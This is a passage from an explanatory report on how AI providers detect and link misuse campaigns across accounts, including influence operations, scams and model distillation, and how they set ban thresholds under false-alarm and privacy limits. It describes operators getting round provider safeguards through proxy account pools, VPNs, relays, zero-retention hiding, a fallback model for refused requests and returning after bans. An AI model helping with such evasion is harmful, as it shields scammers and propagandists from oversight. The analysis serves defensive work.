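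Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. If the operator divided them evenly, each account produced three or four batches, too few to stand out by volume. But 29 accounts that all ask for the same quantities (15, three and 15) are very unlikely to be independent. Timing would have been a poor way to link the accounts to the published videos, because a second program scheduled YouTube uploads a month ahead.

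Anthropic found the accounts through internal investigations and built detections around the operator's behaviour afterwards.

In another case, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, so a graph built from cards, devices and addresses would not have connected them. Anthropic linked them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front. The people involved used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations, build files on people inside Iran and write posts for networks of Instagram accounts.

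The people behind the accounts worked in the same way, using an AI agent platform called Viktor in which each workspace kept its own memory files with banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. One member had loaded the group's founding doctrine for others to reuse. At least four of the people worked for the movement's official media outlets.

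Anthropic could not establish how much central control there was. Committee approvals and references to the leadership made central direction likely, but supporters of a movement can use the same methods without taking orders from anyone. The accounts alone may not contain the evidence needed to tell whether this was one operator or several.

Three Iranian state-aligned operations in the same report described their work in terms of "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a duty. A detector that relied on this phrase would have wrongly grouped them as one operation. Anthropic traced them to separate institutions, partly because the people involved kept naming their employers and locations in conversation, even though they had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide where they were.

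The largest groups of linked accounts belonged to companies that copied Claude through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic forbids doing this to Claude covertly and at scale. It attributes the largest such effort, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account.

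Alibaba mainly used two pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which removed most of the usual links between them. But each request contained the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned the first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Such a move can also be evidence that accounts are linked, because unrelated customers would have no reason to take up the same work just as the first accounts stop.

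Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accounts belonged to proxy services with several customers, so an investigator who treated each pool as a single operator would have blamed Alibaba for its competitors' requests.

### When a reseller stands in between

With resellers, an account is no longer the right unit to link, because one account may serve many customers and one customer's requests may pass through thousands of accounts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe these services, which they call relays, in *What the Middleman Delivers*. A relay decrypts a customer's request, chooses a model provider and forwards the request over a new connection. The provider then sees the relay's address and account, so edges based on these details reach the relay but not the customer.

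Many customers have ordinary reasons for using a relay, such as lower prices, easier payment or access to models unavailable where they live. The bakery operator could send 400 requests through the same account as a student, a translator and a software company. The provider might correctly link that account to 50 others and still not know who wrote to the bakeries.

Relays can also silently replace the requested model with another. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found this in some of the ten commercial services they tested for *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. If the replacement comes from a different company, a campaign can be split between two providers' logs without the operator intending it.

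Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. After 11 to 18 days, the team retested 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven had changed from normal to suspicious or the reverse. The team couldn't tell from the tests whether a relay had switched models, altered the instructions or reused old answers.

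Five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The relays may only be inflating their counts. But if a relay really adds text to each request, it will confuse any provider that links accounts by their prompts. Suppose it adds 3,000 words (roughly 4,200 tokens) of fixed instructions. Two 200-word prompts from unrelated customers will then have a similarity of about 0.88, almost as high as two of the bakery operator's own prompts. The provider would need to remove the text common to the whole account before comparing prompts.

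Both studies observed relays from the customer's side, so neither shows how many provider accounts a relay uses. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests over ten days through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 55 requests per account, or five or six a day, which is no more than an ordinary person might send.

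Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user didn't know the answers came from Claude, and Moonshot was copying them for its own purposes. The exchange therefore involved two separate misuses of Claude, surveillance by the user and copying by Moonshot.

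One response is to make each session, rather than each account, a node in the graph and connect sessions that share material such as standing instructions, project files or targets. This should work best for operators who return to a long project, like the coding-agent users in Pham and colleagues' study. Operators who request one short letter at a time leave much less material to link.

A cooperative reseller can send customer identifiers, but the proxy services in Anthropic's report had strong reasons not to. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and account data that suggest a proxy network, then tries to attribute the traffic to a particular organisation before acting, so that it doesn't have to ban accounts one by one. It can also require suspected resellers to verify their identity, but this identifies the account holder, who may not know much about the customers.

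## Setting thresholds under false alarms and privacy limits

Once a provider has scored its accounts and linked some of them, it has to decide how much evidence justifies a flag and what to do with flagged accounts. Campaigns are so rare that even a very accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. The provider could often identify the false alarms by reading the conversations, but it may have promised not to read them or may have already deleted them.

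### Why rarity matters

The running score for single accounts wrongly flagged about 1 in 20,000 ordinary accounts. Suppose a provider applies it to 10 million busy accounts, of which 100 belong to campaigns. It would flag nearly all of those 100, but also about 500 ordinary accounts, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

Precision depends on the share of accounts that belong to campaigns (*π*), the share of those accounts that the detector flags (*d*) and the false-positive rate (*f*):

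$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example *π* is 0.00001, *d* is about 0.99 and *f* is 0.00005. If 1,000 of the accounts belonged to campaigns, about two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. If only ten did, about one flag in 51 would be correct. For nine in ten flags to be correct with 100 campaign accounts, the provider would have to cut false alarms from 500 to about 11, a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 900,000.

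Even a rate of 1 in 20,000 is optimistic. If one honest account in 100 triggers the classifier as often as a campaign does, there will be about 100,000 false alarms, and only one flag in a thousand will be correct.

Narrowing the search to a more suspicious group reduces false alarms, but not always enough. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

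### Adding a second signal

Suppose the provider also looks for accounts that send prompts in large, regular batches, which 80% of campaign accounts do but only 1% of honest ones. If the two signals are independent among honest accounts, only five of the 500 false alarms will also show the second signal.

Being flagged by the classifier and working in batches probably aren't independent. A marketing company writes urgent, flattering letters, which the classifier may flag, and it also writes them in batches. Suppose 40% of the wrongly flagged accounts work in batches.

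| What the provider requires | Campaign accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| First signal only | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Both signals, independent | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| Both signals, correlated | 80 | 200 | 29% |

The provider therefore needs to know how common the second signal is among honest accounts it has already flagged. It can estimate this by having reviewers check a sample of flagged accounts. A signal from a different source, such as a stolen payment card, should help more than another measure of how the customer writes letters.

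Requiring both signals loses 20 of the campaign accounts. This matters less if the provider can link them to the other 80.

### Choosing a response

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account belongs to a campaign, *H* the harm from leaving a campaign account open, and *C* the harm from banning an honest customer. If the only choices are to ban the account or leave it alone, a ban does more good than harm when

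$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as leaving a campaign account open, the provider should ban an account only when the probability that it belongs to a campaign is above 90%. If only one flag in six is correct, banning a flagged account makes sense only when leaving a campaign account open is more than five times as bad as a wrongful ban. That might be true for weapons development, but it is harder to argue for a scam that charges a fake 180-euro fee.

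An automatic ban is the fastest response and needs no staff, but honest customers can lose their work, and one software fault can affect many of them at once. In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that an issue had left some accounts "incorrectly suspended". It restored them the same day, and Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes.

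Human review can distinguish cases that look the same to a classifier. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing 600 flags takes 200 hours, which a small team can manage, but it could not review 100,000. An operator who poses as a trademark agent may also fool the reviewer. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that it typically found the violations behind account terminations through manual review, and that a person also read the appeals.

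A rate limit gives the provider more time and burdens honest customers less than closing their accounts would. With a limit of 50 letters a day, the bakery operator needs eight days to write 400, and a real marketer has to wait but keeps the account. The harm still continues, though more slowly, and an operator with enough accounts can avoid the limit altogether. OpenAI's automated system warns users about violations before it ends their access for repeated misuse. This gives honest people a chance to change what they do, but it also lets operators know they have been noticed.

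Watching accounts for longer gives the provider more evidence. In the running-score example, suppose the provider waits until each account has 4,000 exchanges instead of 2,000 and raises the threshold from 40 flags to 75. It will still catch nearly all the campaign accounts, and chance alone will produce only about five false alarms among the 10 million accounts, but each campaign account will have written another 2,000 messages by then. Waiting also doesn't protect an honest customer whose work triggers the classifier as often as a campaign does, because that customer's score keeps rising too.

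A provider can combine these responses. It might preserve the records of an account with one weak signal, have a person review accounts like the 600 above, and ban automatically only when independent signals agree.

### Honest customers who look like campaigns

Marketers resemble the bakery operator most closely, because their messages also praise the recipient and set a deadline, and they ask for hundreds of versions. A translation agency submits letters from many unrelated people through one account, with the same instructions each time. Some of those letters may be scams that a victim or the police want translated.

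A companion-app developer runs many affectionate personas from a system prompt similar to the one the deceptive dating apps use. An honest developer tells users they're talking to software, but may do so on a sign-up page that the AI provider never sees.

Customers who use a VPN for privacy may appear to be in another country. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so a VPN could make a permitted customer appear to break this rule.

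A wave of ChatGPT account closures in November 2026 shows how false alarms might look to customers. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paying user who suspected that switching between VPN locations had led to the closure. This user belonged to an OpenAI access programme for security work and signed in with a physical security key. Another user was told that their account was linked to one OpenAI had already closed, but denied ever having a second account. These details come from the users themselves, and OpenAI had not published an overall explanation or the total number of closures.

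Security researchers are another difficult group. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised. The article also says that in early November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. Such a limit makes account farms more expensive but may also affect families and small companies.

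### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software presumably made most of the decisions. The table compares this period with two earlier ones, using figures from Anthropic (2025) and later Anthropic reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
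| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These figures aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate, which requires the number of honest accounts and how many of them Anthropic wrongly banned. The 42,000 reversals, 0.4% of all bans, do suggest that tens of thousands of bans in early 2026 were mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since a company that opens thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest customers don't appeal either, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some appeals.

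The share of successful appeals tripled in 2026, possibly because Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them. The totals also combine bans made for several reasons, including harmful use, breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. They don't show how many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to misuse campaigns, or how accurately Anthropic identifies such accounts.

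OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or reversals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company's EU data, published in separate spreadsheets, count warnings as suspensions. The data also cover only EU users and may count several actions for one piece of content.

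An appeals process can also hide mistakes, because a wrong decision that can't be reopened will never count as a reversal. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) describes losing an appeal to OpenAI and blames the ban on a mass suspension that OpenAI later reversed. OpenAI staff replied that the ban came a day before that incident and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. They also said that support can't reopen a final decision.

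Reversal rates at other online services can depend a lot on the kind of decision and the process. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. Maynard found in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that the rate in late 2025 ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Many of these decisions concerned posts or products rather than accounts, so Anthropic's 10.6% reversal rate doesn't show that its bans are more accurate than those of a platform with a higher rate.

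Independent review would be better evidence, but reviewers need to see what the customer did. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms fail to provide the content in the vast majority of account-suspension cases. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share user data with the centre without an agreement that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Data protection rules can therefore make it harder for users to prove that a ban was wrong.

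### When the provider keeps nothing

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still block an openly harmful request, but the provider can't search 400 separate bakery letters for a shared template because it hasn't kept their text.

Short retention causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an operator makes 2,000 requests at ten a day, and the provider deletes everything after 30 days. The provider then has only 300 exchanges from the account at any time, which would contain about nine flags for a campaign account and three for an ordinary one. A threshold of 12 flags would wrongly catch about 1 in 16,000 ordinary accounts, close to the earlier rate, but would catch only 19% of campaign accounts instead of over 99%. The drawback for the operator is that the campaign takes 200 days.

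Privacy rules can limit what the provider keeps more in some regions than in others. A business that wants OpenAI to store its API data outside the United States must first get approval for special abuse-monitoring controls, most of which limit what OpenAI logs or what its staff may read. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can withdraw zero retention for particular models, then keep and read exchanges that its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a customer running a misuse campaign.

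Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its traffic. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a research grant application that raised safety concerns. Anthropic's investigators found that the request would normally have gone through this platform, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform also sent its traffic through US infrastructure to get around the regional block.

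The platform's developers were less careful with their own work, using Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service. There, they called the scientists customers and complained about blocked requests. They built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and later added a test that failed if any sensitive request reached Claude.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic concluded that it needs both retained data and ways to verify users' identities.

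The case supports that conclusion, although Anthropic has an interest in it. Zero retention hid the pattern across the platform's users, and much of what Anthropic learned seems to have come from accounts without it. Still, the classifier blocked the original request without needing any history. Anthropic also says the people in its biology cases are working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm.

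### The case for privacy

Defenders of zero retention point out that a company may have no right to let an AI provider keep its data. OpenAI's customers handle health records, financial data and confidential research, and requiring them to let the provider store this data can conflict with promises they made to the people concerned. Anthropic's customers told it much the same, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some must follow strict rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, even to check for abuse.

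Storing conversations also creates a risk that someone will steal or subpoena them. Governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for user content in the first half of 2026. OpenAI noted in its response to data demands by *The New York Times* that the law can require it to keep API logs beyond the usual 30 days.

The base-rate arithmetic strengthens this argument, because reviewers who open all 600 flagged accounts in the first example will read the private conversations of 500 innocent customers to find 100 campaign accounts. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and ConductAtlas, a commentary site, notes that even 30-day abuse logs may need justification under that rule.

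Anthropic responded by limiting who can read the data. Since June 2026, it has kept exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged data longer than 30 days, so even a weak flag can preserve evidence for a slower investigation.

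These limits depend on the provider's policy, which the provider can revise, as the June 2026 change shows. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and related technology can give stronger guarantees than policy alone.

A provider can also keep less data. Metadata such as times, batch sizes and payment details contains many behavioural signatures. OpenAI counts classifier results as metadata too, so a provider could add an exchange's result to a running score and delete the exchange itself. It could also keep a MinHash signature of each prompt to look for templates. But once the text is gone, the provider can't apply a new detector to it. When Anthropic built its detections for the Kenyan tweets and the French news sites, for example, old scores would have been of little use in looking for earlier cases.

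Automated summaries, like those Clio produces, retain more of the meaning. But a summary such as "letters about trademark renewal" would still omit the payment link that connects two accounts, and a more detailed one might include private information.

In the newest approach, software compares exchanges before they are deleted, in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such systems in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that the system looks for patterns across requests and writes a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team that contains no prompts or responses. This suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, but it would work poorly if the customer were running the misuse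 campaign, because the customer would receive the warning.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long a period the system covers. A patient operator could still spread requests over a longer period. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible companies temporary zero retention for their own internal applications, with real-time classifiers still running, according to its *Covered Models* page.

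In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the company learns the type and severity of a suspected violation but not what the customer wrote. It can use this information to decide whether to act, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant exchanges. An honest marketing agency could probably clear itself this way, but a law firm might have to choose between keeping its access to the model and protecting its clients' confidentiality.

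## Exchanging leads, banning accounts and tracking returns

A baker can find out that the fee is fake by phoning the trademark office, but the provider can't tell this from the prompts. Anthropic says it can't follow an influence operation once the content is live, and then depends on public research, data from other platforms and news reports. Outside information can also start an investigation, because a provider with a copy of one published message can search its records for the account that requested it.

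### Matching a message to an account

Unique text makes this search more conclusive. If fifty scammers copy the same letter from a forum, finding it in one customer's account doesn't show which of them sent it to a particular bakery. But a letter that a model wrote for that bakery alone was probably generated in only one account. The provider can then read the prompt, find the other 399 letters and look for accounts that share the operator's payment card.

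Longer messages give stronger evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 other customers each ask the model for a post on the same subject, and each word has an even chance of matching the corresponding word of the post under investigation. If that post has ten words, on average about one of the 1,000 posts would match every word by chance. If it has 40 words, the chance that any of them would match every word is about one in a billion.

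Operators often change the text before they publish it. In February 2026, OpenAI described a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but somebody had removed the em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A checksum would miss this match, but a program that ignores punctuation would find it. Replacing one word in the middle of a 150-word letter still leaves a shingle similarity of 145/151, or about 0.96.

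Video is more difficult because an investigator would have to transcribe it before searching for a match. The operators of "Stop News", a Russian network of fake news sites, had ChatGPT write scripts and translate them into French. An AI-generated newsreader then read some of the scripts aloud on YouTube and TikTok.

None of this works if the provider has already deleted the output. For example, the output may be gone by the time a journalist exposes a campaign that ended three months earlier.

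Investigators can also work in the opposite direction, from an account to its published outputs. Of the six Rybar tweets that OpenAI traced to one prompt, the most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI text. It also traced posts on four Telegram channels to a single batch of outputs. Two of the posts quoted the other two, which would have looked to readers like separate people reacting to each other.

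OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from the ChatGPT user to these accounts, which also seem to have posted material from other sources. The match proves where the words came from, but the people who posted them may have been the user's colleagues, customers or allies.

Professional editing leaves fewer exact matches. Anthropic banned a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles. It found one exact match, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and some slightly changed headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti. It couldn't determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

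### Where leads come from

The investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic a lead on an operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to write daily material for a radio station. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, and a radio broadcast leaves no text for an investigator to find online.

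The rest of the account's activity revealed much more. Its user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score staff articles to help decide whom to fire. The user also forged government documents and tracked opposition politicians. The outside reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

AI companies also give each other leads. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then investigated and found the Kenyan account that wrote tweets in batches of 50.

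Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found an account, probably in Russia, that wrote articles about African politics. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. Investigators can use a byline like this to connect articles that share no wording.

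Sign-up details can do the same. The Chinese-language phishing group that looked into using DeepSeek had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI could connect the account to the phishing without comparing any text.

In another case from the same October 2025 report, scammers, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages that they sent in bulk to US phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The messages invited people to join WhatsApp groups, where half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing their investments. The scammers had used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, so the supposed investors' messages all came from one source.

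After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages blaming a competitor for falsely reporting them, and sent one to the same investigator. According to OpenAI, it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had each shared information about scammers that contributed to further investigations and enforcement. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts, but only WhatsApp could close the groups.

### What companies share, and what stops them

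Companies mostly exchange *indicators*, details that another company can search for, such as web domains, email addresses and account names. Anthropic, for example, published a sample of the French agency's fake news sites and an identifier for the web deployment that hosted all of them. A provider can share such indicators without revealing a customer's conversations.

The AI companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, with protections for confidentiality and antitrust compliance. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their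 models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the US think tank FDD.

This channel seems less suited to scams. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as involving unauthorized access to AI models or manipulation of them. The bakery operator may just pay for an account and ask for letters, which would threaten bakers rather than the model. The Kenyan case shows that companies share leads about political campaigns, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that tip went through the Forum.

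Legal uncertainty is another obstacle. In a 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies' doubts about what they are allowed to share can undermine the exchange, and called for clearer rules and protections. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from working together even when doing so would clearly be beneficial. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American advocacy group, asked US antitrust agencies for a "safe harbor", a guarantee that companies can collaborate on AI safety and cybersecurity without facing an antitrust case.

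Sharing a phishing domain is easier to defend on antitrust grounds than sharing a list of banned customers, because competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone could be accused of an illegal boycott. A shared ban list would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly banned a security researcher, that researcher could lose access to every leading model at once.

Leads can also be malicious. The Chinese user who had ChatGPT polish reports on "cyber special operations" described how operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of false complaints about Hui's replies. X did restrict the account, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had filed the complaints. The user also quoted a security official who said that operators had forged US court documents to try to get a platform to remove content.

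A provider therefore has to check a lead against its own records, as Anthropic did in the Central African and Kenyan cases. If an accuser supplies a message and the provider can't find it in the accused customer's account, the accusation has little support. Even if the message is there, the provider still has to decide whether the customer did anything wrong.

### Banning one account or the whole organisation

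A match identifies one account, but the operator may have ten. Suppose the bakery operator splits the 400 letters evenly among ten accounts, and a baker complains when each account has written 20 of its 40 letters. Banning only the matched account prevents 20 letters, while banning all ten prevents 200. However, the provider has direct evidence against only one account. Before banning the others, it should find something specific to the campaign in each, such as the same payment page, because banning accounts for sharing a VPN address could also ban the dental practice.

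In the Central African, French and Kenyan cases, Anthropic banned the organisation as well as the account. It doesn't say whether "organisation" means the company itself or only the customer record that groups its users. If only the record was banned, the company might be able to open another under a new name.

A ban also has to come early if accounts are cheap. In the earlier bakery example, 400 letters brought in about four payments of 180 euros, or 1.80 euros per letter. If a replacement account costs the operator 10 euros, it becomes profitable after six letters. If it costs 300 euros, it has to last for 167 letters, and the operator loses 120 euros if the ban comes after 100. This ignores the operator's other costs, but it explains why providers want to make accounts harder to replace.

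*Identity verification* is one way to do this. The provider asks for a phone number, an identity document or company records, and refuses to open a new account for anyone it has already banned. A phone number is weak evidence, since the Iranian operators in Anthropic's report verified their accounts with foreign numbers. Operators can also steal access from people who have passed the checks. One group created fraudulent resellers that advertised cheap access to Claude and collected the Anthropic credentials of everyone who signed up.

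Some operators, such as the French agency and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, are real companies that could pass a check under their own names. BBS, an Istanbul technology company, sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections through about a thousand fake X accounts. Verification would probably not have kept either company out at first, but it might make a ban harder to evade, because new directors and company records take more effort to obtain than a new email address.

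An operator can also recruit people with clean records. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who they were working for. Nothing suggests that these employees opened ChatGPT accounts for the operation, but people in their position could pass an identity check without lying.

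### Operators who come back

OpenAI says that scammers, especially large scam centres, very often try to restart after a ban with some changes to their behaviour. Some operators also prepare for bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably working for a Chinese technology company, that uploaded its own guide to running fake Facebook accounts. The guide recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination.

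Stop News is the best-documented case of a banned operation returning. OpenAI first exposed the operation in October 2024, and a year later reported that it had banned new accounts linked to it. The operators now generated far fewer images and made more short videos, but still wrote for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain. VIGINUM, a French government agency, noted that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports on it.

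After closing a case, a provider has a set of accounts that it knows to be abusive, which it usually lacks, and it can build a detector that looks for the same behaviour in new accounts. A detector based on the large number of images would have become less useful when Stop News changed its habits. One based on the names of the fake outlets would still have worked, because the operators had put effort into those sites and kept using them.

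Anthropic built such detectors after the Central African and Bangladeshi cases, among others. It expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again. But it has also published the exact batch sizes the operator used, so the operator can now change them.

Publishing can still help other providers connect related operations. Anthropic's public report on a political influence operation in 2025 allowed OpenAI to connect it to "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A provider could publish the domains and social media accounts that other defenders need and share the behavioural signatures only with trusted partners.

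It is harder to say whether a ban reduces an operation's impact when the operator returns. Stop News still had a small audience in 2025. Its main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets, but its YouTube channel with the AI newsreader had about 255,000 views. OpenAI also lowered its assessment of the operation's reach, but only because researchers had shown that Stop News's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. That is evidence that OpenAI had overrated the operation in 2024, not that the ban had weakened it.

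Some other operators returned quickly, while others aren't known to have returned. The research platform that used zero data retention to hide was back within days, and Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. When an operator doesn't reappear, the provider can't easily tell whether they gave up, moved to another model or came back unnoticed.

### Moving to other models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek or Qwen. If banned operators switch to one, detection may only move the abuse to where nobody can monitor it.

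The Chinese "cyber special operations" case offers some support for this. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, covering five of the plan's six themes. The refusal had not stopped the campaign and may hardly have delayed it.

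But it isn't clear that another model replaced ChatGPT. The user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The user also claimed that 300 people in the province worked on such operations, so people may have written many of the posts themselves. Hardly anyone saw the posts OpenAI found. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably hurt it more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

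The same user kept returning to ChatGPT for editing, even though local models were apparently available. The two Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs to get around the company's block on China, then used ChatGPT to generate posts criticising American AI and technology policy. OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't use a Chinese model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators who also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. They promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose index of countries' "sovereignty" favoured Russia. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) reported on the fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian operation that invented journalists.

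Most of these operators divided their work instead of moving it all to one place:

| Operation | Work with ChatGPT | Work without ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Editing status reports | The campaign against Takaichi |
| Stop News | Articles, video scripts and prompts for video models | The AI newsreader |
| Articles by "Manuel Godsin" | Articles, posts and prompts for images | At least one image, apparently from Google's Gemini |
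| International Burke Institute | Social media posts and logos | Website articles, many of them copied |
| Research centre in Latin America | Fake leaked documents | Research by local employees |

These cases contradict the claim that detection drives abusers away from commercial models altogether. They can't show how many have left, because OpenAI finds only operators who use its models and would miss one who switched completely to an open-weight model after a ban.

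Using a commercial model for even part of a campaign can expose the rest. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT only to generate promotional posts, but those posts led OpenAI to the institute's website. Of 36 articles sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including one on migration that the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science. If the operators had written the posts with a local model, OpenAI would have had no account to start from.

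Social platforms could measure displacement better than AI companies can. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind a Chinese campaign about the South China Sea, the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found that part of the campaign's network on X was still operating. The operators may have switched models, written posts by hand or used posts they had stockpiled. X could compare the number and style of the posts before and after the ban, but OpenAI would first have to tell it which accounts to examine and when the ban took effect.

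## Estimating how many campaigns are missed

Threat reports can't show a provider's recall, because they list only the campaigns it found and chose to publish. A provider that published nine cases might have found nine out of ten campaigns and published them all, or found 90 out of 9,000 and published a tenth of the 90.

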